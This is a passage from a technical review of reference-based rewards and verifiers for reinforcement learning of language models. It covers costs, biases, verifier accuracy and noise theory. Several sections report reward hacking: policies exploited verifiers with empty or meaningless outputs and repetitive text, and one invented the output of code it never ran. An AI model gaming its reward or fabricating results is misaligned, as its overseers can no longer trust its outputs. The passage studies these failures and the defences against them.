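In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the trained policy answered the question about distances with "Cepheid variables", while the reference was "cepheid variable stars". A probability reward depends on how likely the policy was to write the reference instead. Gupta and Joshi conclude that VeriFree avoids the false positives of model verifiers but brings back the false negatives of exact match. They also conclude that probability rewards in general give correct paraphrases too little credit.

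Zhou and colleagues reply that a pretrained model already has a general grasp of correctness, so one phrasing is enough to train it, as in supervised fine-tuning. They tested this by adding equivalent correct answers to a set of maths problems, and accuracy improved only slightly. Comparing rollouts for the same question also helps, because if the policy favours another wording to the same degree after every piece of reasoning, all the rewards shrink together and their order stays the same. The order can still change when the reasoning settles on a particular wording.

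Yu and colleagues have more direct evidence. People labeled eight answers to each of 50 general questions as correct or incorrect. The mean probability ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a trained verifier and 61% for a rule-based one. It also barely correlated with response length (−0.06), so the reward doesn't seem to share the length bias of many reward models.

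These questions had definite answers. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) argues that VeriFree and RLPR are unsuitable for creative writing because they assume a unique correct answer. A story can be good even if the policy would almost never have written it word for word.

### The policy as its own measure

The policy's own probabilities determine its reward, so the measure changes with every update. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of such methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a reward included the probability of the response itself, as computed by a frozen model, and the policy learned to write long, repetitive text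 that was easy to predict. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Yu and colleagues answer that RLPR rewards the probability of the reference, which comes from outside the policy. If the policy becomes more certain of a wrong answer, the reference becomes less probable and the reward falls, whereas a reward for certainty alone would rise. Their test against human labels doesn't settle this question, because one model wrote the answers and other models supplied the probabilities.

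The length of the training runs gives some further support. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which every reward based only on a policy's own outputs led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Zhou and colleagues trained with VeriFree for 3,000 to 4,000 steps and still ended with large gains, although steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable.

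## Can another model judge agreement with the reference?

A language model that compares rollouts with their references accepts many correct answers that rules reject. It also works in subjects such as medicine and law, where answers are often phrases. But a model verifier is trained, like a reward model, and in several experiments the policy learned to produce outputs that earned the full reward without containing an answer.

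### What the reference adds

Judging a maths answer without a reference can be as hard for a reward model as solving the problem. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likens it to finding the first mistake in a solution. A verifier with the reference only needs to compare two answers, so it can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without doing the trigonometry needed to find it.

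Yan and colleagues tested how much a reference helps by having models mark 2,000 answers, half of them correct, to 1,000 reasoning questions. Qwen3-32B was right 95.8% of the time with the reference and 78.9% without it. They also tested six reward models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model with the highest RewardBench score, 93.3%, ranked the correct answer higher in only 63.5% of pairs, and the most accurate of the six did so in 78%.

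Smaller models depend on the reference even more in specialized subjects. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which covers perovskite solar cells, two Qwen3 models without the answer key accepted 46% and 58% of the wrong answers. Their agreement with the true verdicts was close to chance.

### How accurate model verifiers are

Yan and colleagues' benchmark, *VerifyBench*, also has a hard set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models split three to two. The table shows how often each verifier gave the right verdict. The last two are models trained specifically for verification.

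| Verifier | Ordinary set | Hard set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-3B | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |

Math-Verify does badly on the ordinary set because half the answers are multiple-choice options or text, which it wasn't designed for. It scores 85.6% on numbers alone. The hard set is deliberately unrepresentative, and 709 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, almost as high as GPT-4o. Typical errors include rejecting a list because its items are in a different order, or an expression because the policy didn't simplify it.

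A different benchmark with the same name, by Xuzhao Li, Xuchen Li and colleagues (2025), has about 4,000 university-level science questions. Specialized verifiers missed valid variants of an answer, while general models accepted more of them but also accepted more wrong answers. When the verifiers read complete responses, which averaged about 4,600 tokens, xVerify-9B recognized 54% of the correct maths answers and a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recognized 92%. Huang and colleagues gave the smaller xVerify-3B only the extracted final answer, and it recognized at least 92% of the correct answers in each of their four maths datasets. The data differ, but verifying is probably easier when the model doesn't have to find the answer in pages of reasoning.

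Results from 2026 also vary with the task. In *DocScope* (2026), every judge agreed with people on more than 96% of 150 answers to questions about long documents. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B as the verifier in training and reports 82 to 88% agreement with people across five kinds of task, including summarization. Gupta and Joshi cite a much worse verifier, which accepted 33.6% of the incorrect answers to MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

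### When the judge's knowledge conflicts with the reference

A model verifier doesn't always use the reference it gets. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade answers strictly against them. A false answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed.

Replacing the reference with a random answer of the same type reduced GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on a set of science questions from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. The judges' main error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement was an answer the judge would have given, so the judges could follow the instructions but often relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference.

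Larger models were not reliably better, and prompts with more detailed instructions or step-by-step reasoning did not fix the problem. Models trained to reason did much better. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%.

Random replacements are often absurd, and plausible ones usually caused smaller drops. In training, most references are right, so conflicts between the judge and the reference should be much rarer. They can still arise when a fact has changed since the judge's training or when the judge is mistaken. The policy may then lose its reward for a correct answer that matches the reference.

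### Reasoning verifiers, direct verdicts and hybrids

Huang and colleagues call a verifier generative if it writes out a comparison before giving a verdict, and discriminative if it outputs only the verdict. In one of their examples, a generative verifier converts 45° to radians step by step and concludes that it equals π/4.

A direct verdict takes a token or two, whereas Yan and colleagues put the cost of a verifier that generates text on a par with that of producing the rollout. A direct verdict also makes a graded reward easy to compute. In Su and colleagues' version, it is essentially

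r = P( "yes" | question, reference, last line of the rollout )

so a verifier that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 pays a reward of 0.7 instead of 1.

A hybrid verifier runs the rules first and uses the model to check only the rollouts the rules reject. This saves computing power and prevents the model from rejecting correct answers that the rules accepted. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify recognized 94% of correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recognized 77% by itself, because small models can overthink simple cases. Together they recognized 97%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

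The policy can still exploit the judge model in the hybrid design, however. Nearly every wrong rollout fails the rule-based check and goes to the judge model, so any wrong answer that model accepts still earns a reward.

### Medicine, economics and other subjects

Su and colleagues used direct-verdict verifiers to extend training to subjects where rules work poorly. They took college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and psychology, and removed the multiple-choice options so the policy had to write its own answers. They also used school maths questions whose reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words. By their count, rules could verify the answers to only 60.3% of the maths problems and 45.4% of the exam questions.

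To make a verifier that needs less compute, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B. The judged rollouts came from a policy during reinforcement learning, so the training data included the formatting errors and changing quality that the verifier would have to handle in use. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with each reward on 30,000 questions. They trained the policy using RLOO, an algorithm that also compares rollouts for the same prompt.

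| Training | Maths | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Rules | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| 72B verifier, yes or no | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| 7B verifier, yes or no | 63.0% | 28.1% |
| 7B verifier, probability of "yes" | 62.9% | 30.0% |

The small verifier did about as well as its teacher. The graded reward helped on the exam questions with this algorithm but made no difference with another. As the number of training questions increased from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy on the exam questions rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the 7B verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. The rule was crude, since it only checked whether the reference appeared somewhere in the answer. A model could exploit this by mentioning many possibilities, but Su and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

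Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final test, which weakens the comparison. The 7B verifier had learned from Qwen2.5-72B's judgments, so a policy trained to satisfy that verifier may have learned to write answers that Qwen2.5-72B in particular accepts. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa above 0.86), but the two models could share a weakness.

The test may also partly measure formatting. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong maths model, scored 26.6% on the maths questions, well below the untrained 7B policy. The judge saw only the last line of each answer, so some of the gains from training may come from learning to state the answer clearly in that line.

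### The hybrid verifier in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared Math-Verify alone with three hybrids that each added a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning verifier. One hybrid used the distilled DeepSeek model as released. Another used a copy they fine-tuned on about 20,000 of the model's own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. The third used general-verifier, which other researchers had trained as a verifier. The first two columns show average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after training on each dataset, and the last shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

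| Verifier | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Hybrid, model as released | 57.3% | – | – |
| Hybrid, fine-tuned copy | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Hybrid, general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The hybrid with the released model beat the rules by 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and added 25.7% to the training time. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose most, from 15.3% to 20.4%. A hybrid's advantage was larger on the science data, where the rules reject more than half of the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report a similar gain for TinyV, the small verifier that Xu and colleagues built to review answers that rules reject. TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% slower.

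On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but the policy trained with the fine-tuned copy learned to exploit it. After about 450 steps of training on DeepScaleR, the reward rose suddenly. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade 1,000 rollouts at each checkpoint, and its scores did not rise with the reward and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, before the collapse. The same verifier failed after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on the science data, where the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

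Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a hybrid that used xVerify-3B, which gives direct verdicts. The gap between its rewards and GPT-4o's never exceeded 0.004. AIME accuracy reached 21.7% near the end of the run, the highest in these DeepScaleR experiments.

### Why accuracy on a fixed set missed the problem

The fixed test set contained models' attempts to solve the problems. Hardly any would have been a lone symbol, so a verifier could accept every lone symbol as correct and lose almost no accuracy. During training, the policy produces more of whatever earns a reward, so an error too rare to affect the test can come to dominate the rollouts.

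On hard questions, an empty rollout may be the only one in its group that the verifier accepts, and GRPO then reinforces it as strongly as it would the only correct answer in a group. The verifier can also accept an empty output on every question, unlike a correct solution, which has to be different each time.

A judge still needs a minimum level of accuracy. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with different judges. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. Above that level, a judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much the policy improves. In another comparison Gupta and Joshi describe, xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

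Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including empty symbols, meaningless text and text written to sway the verdict. On the six kinds they highlight, xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of the answers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 11 to 35%, and the released model it came from accepted 5 to 26%. Size helped only partly. Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3%, but a maths-specialized model of the same size accepted up to 37.8%.

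Even this test doesn't fully explain the training results. The released model accepted meaningless text more often than the fine-tuned copy did (20.8% against 10.6%), yet the policy exploited only the copy. General-verifier accepted some worthless answers up to 28.5% of the time, and the policy showed no sign of exploiting it on Skywork-OR1 or the science data. Huang and colleagues suggest their policies were too weak to exploit the released model. Chance probably plays a part too, because a policy has to produce a worthless answer before training can reinforce it.

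They give two reasons why direct verdicts are safer. Text in the rollout can steer the reasoning that a verifier writes before its verdict, and training only on verdicts may teach a verifier to ignore irrelevant features. Both reasons are plausible, but xVerify's training data also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving the verdict directly. Reasoning also has benefits, as Lee and colleagues' reasoning models followed the reference more faithfully.

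### Empty answers and how to block them

Other researchers have found the same weakness in much larger judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3-70B accepted, on average, 80.6% of short responses that contained no answer, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. When a policy was trained against a vulnerable judge, 94% of its outputs became the same short phrase. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. The judge in that study gave yes-or-no verdicts, so using a binary verdict is not enough on its own to prevent collapse.

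Rewards from a model verifier can rise while quality falls, just as rewards from a reward model can. Showing the verifier only the final answer prevents the length and tone of the reasoning from influencing it, an advantage over a typical reward model. But the risk remains, because the policy also writes the final answer and the verifier still has to interpret it.

Developers can train a judge to reject the outputs that fooled it. In the study with the collapsed runs, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search still found inputs that the improved judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time. Adding more judges may help less than expected because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models provide about two independent votes.

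A stronger judge can also help. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two judges that scored answers against written criteria instead of a reference. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising, but scores from a panel of stronger models improved much less, and performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200. With gpt-oss-120b, the reward stayed close to the panel's scores, and the benchmark score was still improving when training ended.

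Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone when the rules have both high precision and high recall. Otherwise, they recommend combining rules with a model, preferably one that gives its verdict directly. Their GPT-4o checks would also be useful in ordinary training runs, because regrading a sample of rollouts can reveal, before the whole run is wasted, that the policy has begun exploiting the verifier.

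## Do references cost less than reward models, and do they carry biases of their own?

Comparing a rollout with a reference usually takes less computing power than scoring it with a reward model. This saves only a few percent of training time because the trainer spends most of each step generating rollouts and updating the policy. Collecting references or preference labels before training costs more than either kind of scoring. References can also carry biases, though a short mathematical answer shows little of its author's style. A policy rewarded for resembling a full text also learns that text's length, formatting and wording.

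### Building a reward model

Developers who build their own reward model pay for preference labels and for training. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used 82,000 preference pairs for their 72-billion-parameter reward model, taking about 46,000 from two public datasets and generating the rest. To make a pair cheaply, they had a weaker language model answer the real prompt and a stronger one answer a slightly off-topic version of it, then labeled the weaker model's answer as better.

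The reward model also restricted what the researchers could train on. Prompts unlike those in its training data often made runs unstable or caused them to collapse, so the researchers kept to prompts from the preference dataset. In an early run that included maths prompts, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell by 2%. A developer who wants to train on a new kind of task may therefore need new labels.

Many developers avoid these costs by downloading a reward model. Chang and colleagues did this, as did Jiang and colleagues, so their comparisons include the cost of running a reward model but not of building one.

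### Scoring the rollouts

Chang and colleagues report that BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They timed each scorer on a single example and averaged 100 runs.

| Scorer | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| BLEU, SacreBLEU software | 0.0008 |
| BLEU, Hugging Face software | 0.0048 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 0.0393 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 0.0732 |

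The factor of 48 applies to SacreBLEU, but the training runs used the Hugging Face version of BLEU, which is only about 8 times faster than the smaller reward model. Timing one example at a time also puts the reward models at a disadvantage, because a GPU can score many answers at once.

The effect on a whole training step is much smaller. Jiang and colleagues timed steps for a 3-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs, using random rewards as the baseline because they require almost no computation.

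| Reward | Seconds per step | Increase over random rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 121.56 | – |
| BLEU | 122.38 | 0.67% |
| RLVRR (keywords and style checks) | 122.42 | 0.71% |
| RLPR (probability of the reference) | 129.38 | 6.43% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 131.62 | 8.28% |

The reward model added 10 seconds to each step, and BLEU added less than one. Still, replacing the reward model with BLEU or RLVRR shortens the step by only 7%. The reduction would be larger with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and smaller with a policy that takes longer to generate its rollouts. RLVRR's 0.71% also excludes the work done before training, when a language model writes the references, picks the keywords and writes the style checks.

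Some reference-based rewards take longer to compute than a reward model's score. The hybrid verifier that Huang and colleagues tested added 25.7% to training time, even though its language model has only 1.5 billion parameters, because that model writes out its reasoning before each verdict. A run took about three days on 32 GPUs, so the verifier accounts for roughly 15 to 18 hours. The 25.7% figure applies to one maths dataset and excludes the GPT-4o checks that detected reward hacking. The extra time should be greater where rules reject more answers, as they do in science. TinyV added only 6% to the time for each step.

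Tests can take longer still. When Wang and colleagues trained on competitive programming, checking a batch of 128 problems with eight programs each took 1,172 seconds. Checking programs asynchronously, so that the trainer didn't have to wait for each result, cut this to 416 seconds. These programs were self-contained, and testing a change to a large software project is usually more work.

### Obtaining the references

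Language models can write references cheaply. Jiang and colleagues estimate that preparing 10,000 prompts for RLVRR with GPT-4o-mini cost $21.36:

- $8.33 for two additional references per prompt
- $8.77 for key points and keywords
- $4.26 for the style checks

Each prompt already had one reference from an existing dataset. At the same rate, these existing references would have cost about $4 more. The additional references weren't essential, since the average benchmark score was 30.7 with one reference per prompt and 31.1 with three.

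Chang and colleagues spent $352.48 to generate references for 50,000 prompts with three commercial models. Two-thirds of that went to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They trained on at most 5,000 prompts at a time, but they needed references for all 50,000 to select the ones with the lowest BLEU scores.

These figures include the price of using a strong model but not the cost of creating one. Developers of chat models usually train them on human preferences, so a project that doesn't use a reward model may still depend on one that another company trained. Buying references also works only if another model writes better answers than the policy. A company training the strongest model available may have to pay people to write references instead.

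Neither team measured what human-written references cost. Chang and colleagues argue that references from existing datasets or language models are generally cheaper than collecting preferences and training a large reward model. They also say that good references for complex, open-ended tasks can cost even more than preference judgments, but that concern is mainly about tasks for which nobody has yet written good answers.

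Maths references often exist in textbooks and competition archives, but they need checking. Wang and colleagues found scanning and parsing errors in one of their sources. They had DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, attempt each problem up to eight times, and kept only problems where a rule-based verifier marked the majority answer correct. After this and other filters, including one that removed problems that were too easy, fewer than 20,000 of the original 49,000 remained.

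For software, the main work is making old code run. Wang and colleagues noted that earlier projects that ran tests in containers were limited to about 10,000 tasks. SWE-RL had 11 million pull requests to draw on, about a thousand times as many, but used at most 51,200 of them in training (1,600 steps with 32 problems each), about five times as many.

Comparing text also requires work that these counts leave out. Wei and colleagues had to copy millions of repositories, and they used a 70-billion-parameter model to list related files for each pull request. Wang and colleagues avoided containers too, but their semantic comparison scored patches with a 72-billion-parameter language model, the same size as their reward model.

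### How the author affects the reward

When a reward measures resemblance to a reference text, what counts as good depends largely on who wrote the reference. Chang and colleagues tested this on the Chatbot Arena comparisons they had used to evaluate BLEU, with one reference per prompt and nine language models as reference writers. With references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with the human choice more than 72% of the time. With references from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, it agreed 60.9% of the time, less often than always choosing the longer answer (65.1%).

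However, a strong model does not necessarily write good references. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on the Arena leaderboard, but its references gave only 69.5% agreement with people. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the models that wrote references, agreement tended to be lower when the length mismatch was larger (correlation −0.78).

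Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts contain so many unmatched phrases that the differences between answers get lost. BLEU's brevity penalty, which lowers the score of any answer shorter than the reference, may also be responsible. Suppose the two answers have 200 and 250 tokens:

| Reference length | Penalty factor, 200 tokens | Penalty factor, 250 tokens | Advantage of the longer answer |
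| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 360 tokens (1.6 times the average) | 0.45 | 0.64 | 1.4 times |
| 1,000 tokens (about 4.5 times) | 0.018 | 0.050 | 2.7 times |

With the longer reference, the shorter answer needs a much better word match to score higher, so selecting by BLEU comes closer to selecting the longer answer.

Who wrote the references also mattered in training. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts with references from different authors. Before this training, the model averaged 34.3 on their four benchmarks. Training with a reward model on 1,000 prompts raised the average to 44.1.

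| Author of the references | Mean length in tokens | Cost for 50,000 prompts | Average after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Tülu 3* data (people and models) | – | Already available | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 400 | $92.40 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | $237.00 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | No API fee | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | $23.08 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | $0 (experimental version) | 34.6 |

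Gemini's references hardly helped, probably because they were too long. The trainer cut off rollouts at 512 tokens, so the policy usually couldn't match their length and could raise its reward just by writing up to the limit. Among the other models that wrote references, neither price nor strength predicted the result well. References from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters worked almost as well as Claude's. The correlation between a reference model's agreement with people and the trained policy's score was 0.34, which could easily be chance with only five reference models.

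### Which habits the policy inherits

The best evidence on inherited formatting comes from the same paper's main experiment, in which Chang and colleagues counted how many of each trained model's responses contained Markdown.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 48.3% | 57.8% | 42.4% |
| BLEU | 71.2% | 70.9% | 62.1% |
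| Reward model | 90.8% | 84.9% | 90.9% |

Fine-tuning imitates the references directly, so its figures give a rough idea of how often the references use formatting. Training with BLEU produced more formatting than fine-tuning did, but much less than training with the reward model. It also produced longer answers than training with the reward model on both Qwen models, but shorter ones on Llama.

The policy can also pick up habits that aren't in the references. After BLEU training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%, although the phrase appears in fewer than 1% of the references. The versions trained with a reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's original training. An extra word at the start barely changes a long answer's BLEU score, so the reward does little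 to discourage it.

RLVRR is designed to copy style, through style checks that make up half of its reward. In Jiang and colleagues' training run, the policy quickly learned to pass these checks, and the style reward leveled off after about 60 steps while the content reward was still rising.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, the keywords and the checks, so its habits can affect every part of this reward. When Llama3-70B-Instruct wrote all three instead, the average benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 28.9. Llama's references may have been worse, but GPT-4.1-mini, which judged most of the benchmarks, may also favor the style of another OpenAI model. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

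### Where bias disappears and where it moves

The table shows what each kind of comparison can still favor apart from correctness, and where that preference comes from.

| Comparison | What it can still favor | Source of the preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic check of a short answer | Notation the program can parse | The verifier's programmers |
| Tests | Programs that handle the tested cases | The authors of the tests |
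| Edit distance from a patch | Similar names, layout and approach | The developers who wrote the patch |
| Word overlap with a text | Similar length and wording | The author of the reference |
| RLVRR | The same keywords, structure and formatting | The model that wrote the references and checks |
| Probability of a long reference | Reasoning that makes the author's phrasing likely | The author and the policy itself |
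| Model judge with a short reference | Any wording the judge wrongly accepts | The judge's training |

Symbolic checks and tests remove the reward-model biases toward length, confidence and flattery. Comparing outputs with a longer reference text replaces those biases with the preferences of the person who wrote it. If that writer flatters users, a policy trained to match the text will learn to flatter them too.

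A preference inherited from a text usually has a limit, however. If a policy reproduces a 300-word reference and then adds 300 words that don't match, its BLEU score falls because only half of its words match. A reward model biased toward length can keep rewarding additions. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, responses trained with RLVRR grew at first, then became shorter and stabilized, while those trained with a reward model kept getting longer. The limit is a disadvantage when the reference is too short, because the policy then loses reward for adding something useful. But developers can read the references before training and rewrite the ones they dislike, whereas preferences stored in a reward model's parameters are much harder to inspect and change.

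## How much do wrong references and verifier errors harm training?

Random verifier errors usually slow training but still let the policy improve. Systematic errors can do far more harm because the policy can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Wrong references also lower accuracy. Researchers underestimated this harm for a while because some models score better on benchmarks even after training on random rewards.

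### How random errors weaken the reward

Suppose a verifier accepts an incorrect rollout with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, regardless of anything else about the rollout. An incorrect rollout then earns a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − b. If r* is the reward that a perfect verifier would give (1 or 0), both cases fit one formula:

average reward = a + J · r*, where J = 1 − a − b

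Statisticians call J Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from every reward, so the constant a cancels out and only J matters. A perfect verifier has J = 1. If J is 0, correct and incorrect rollouts get the same average reward, and if J is negative, incorrect rollouts get a higher one.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi covers 58 studies of verifier errors and gives measured rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those rates.

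| | Rule-based verifier | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts incorrect answers (a) | 0% | 33.6% |
| Rejects correct answers (b) | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| J | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Signal compared with a perfect verifier, policy right 50% of the time | 90% | 51% |
| The same, policy right 10% of the time | 94% | 31% |

The signal here is the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect rollouts. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in large groups the gap is J / √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. When the policy is right 10% of the time, the language model verifier accepts 0.1 × 0.838 + 0.9 × 0.336, or 39%, of rollouts, and the gap is 1.03. A perfect verifier would accept 10% and give a gap of 3.33. False positives do the most damage on hard questions like this one, where nearly four-fifths of the accepted rollouts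 are wrong.

### Testing the theory

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this gap and use it to predict a whole training run. If p is the probability of an incorrect rollout and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case

dp/dt = −η · J / √(q(1 − q)) · [p(1 − p)]²

According to Rad and colleagues, errors become rarer during training if J is positive and more common if it is negative. The size of J affects only how fast this happens. With J = 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

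To test the effect of verifier errors, one study trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python programs. It treated the programs' test results as correct, then flipped them at random at chosen rates to simulate errors. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | Accepts incorrect | Rejects correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
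| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy moved in the predicted direction for every value of J, but it fell surprisingly steeply at J = −0.1, given how close that is to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses may have grown past the length limit as the policy got worse, and the trainer gives those responses a reward of zero, which lowers J further.

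At J = 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives do, as the formula for the gap predicts. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The paper explains the result with its formula for the end of training, but that formula predicts that false negatives do more harm.

The noisy runs were still behind when the experiment ended, so it doesn't establish that noisy training eventually catches up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a test with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, in which the researchers injected errors and then sampled more rollouts per prompt, but the accuracy gap persisted. This suggests that extra compute doesn't reliably make up for the errors, though it doesn't refute the theory, because more rollouts per prompt are not the same as more training steps.

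The prediction also changes if the developers penalize drift from the starting policy. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so noise permanently lowers accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, and Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered its models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

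The theory assumes that errors depend only on whether a rollout is correct. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors random, and call an error systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the rollout contains, such as a format or a keyword. Many real errors are systematic. For example, a rule that can't parse intervals rejects every correct answer written as an interval.

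To compare the two kinds, they trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. They trained each model for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table shows how often each trained model solved a new sum in one attempt.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
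| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

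Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

Systematic false positives did much more harm. When the verifier counted near misses as correct, it accepted almost every rollout by about step 50, so the policy had nothing left to learn from. Even the improvement in these runs may be smaller than it looks, because the untrained Qwen model already solves 53.3% of the sums when it chooses tokens less randomly, and training tends to make its choices less random.

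"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because each word led to a different way of answering. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. One reported −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

The theory of random errors can't account for this collapse. The "python" verifier never rejects a correct answer, so b is 0 and J = 1 − a is never negative, which under the theory means accuracy should never fall.

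Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the rollouts containing the trigger, so it is positive if those rollouts are better than average. They trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward (of 1) |
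| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

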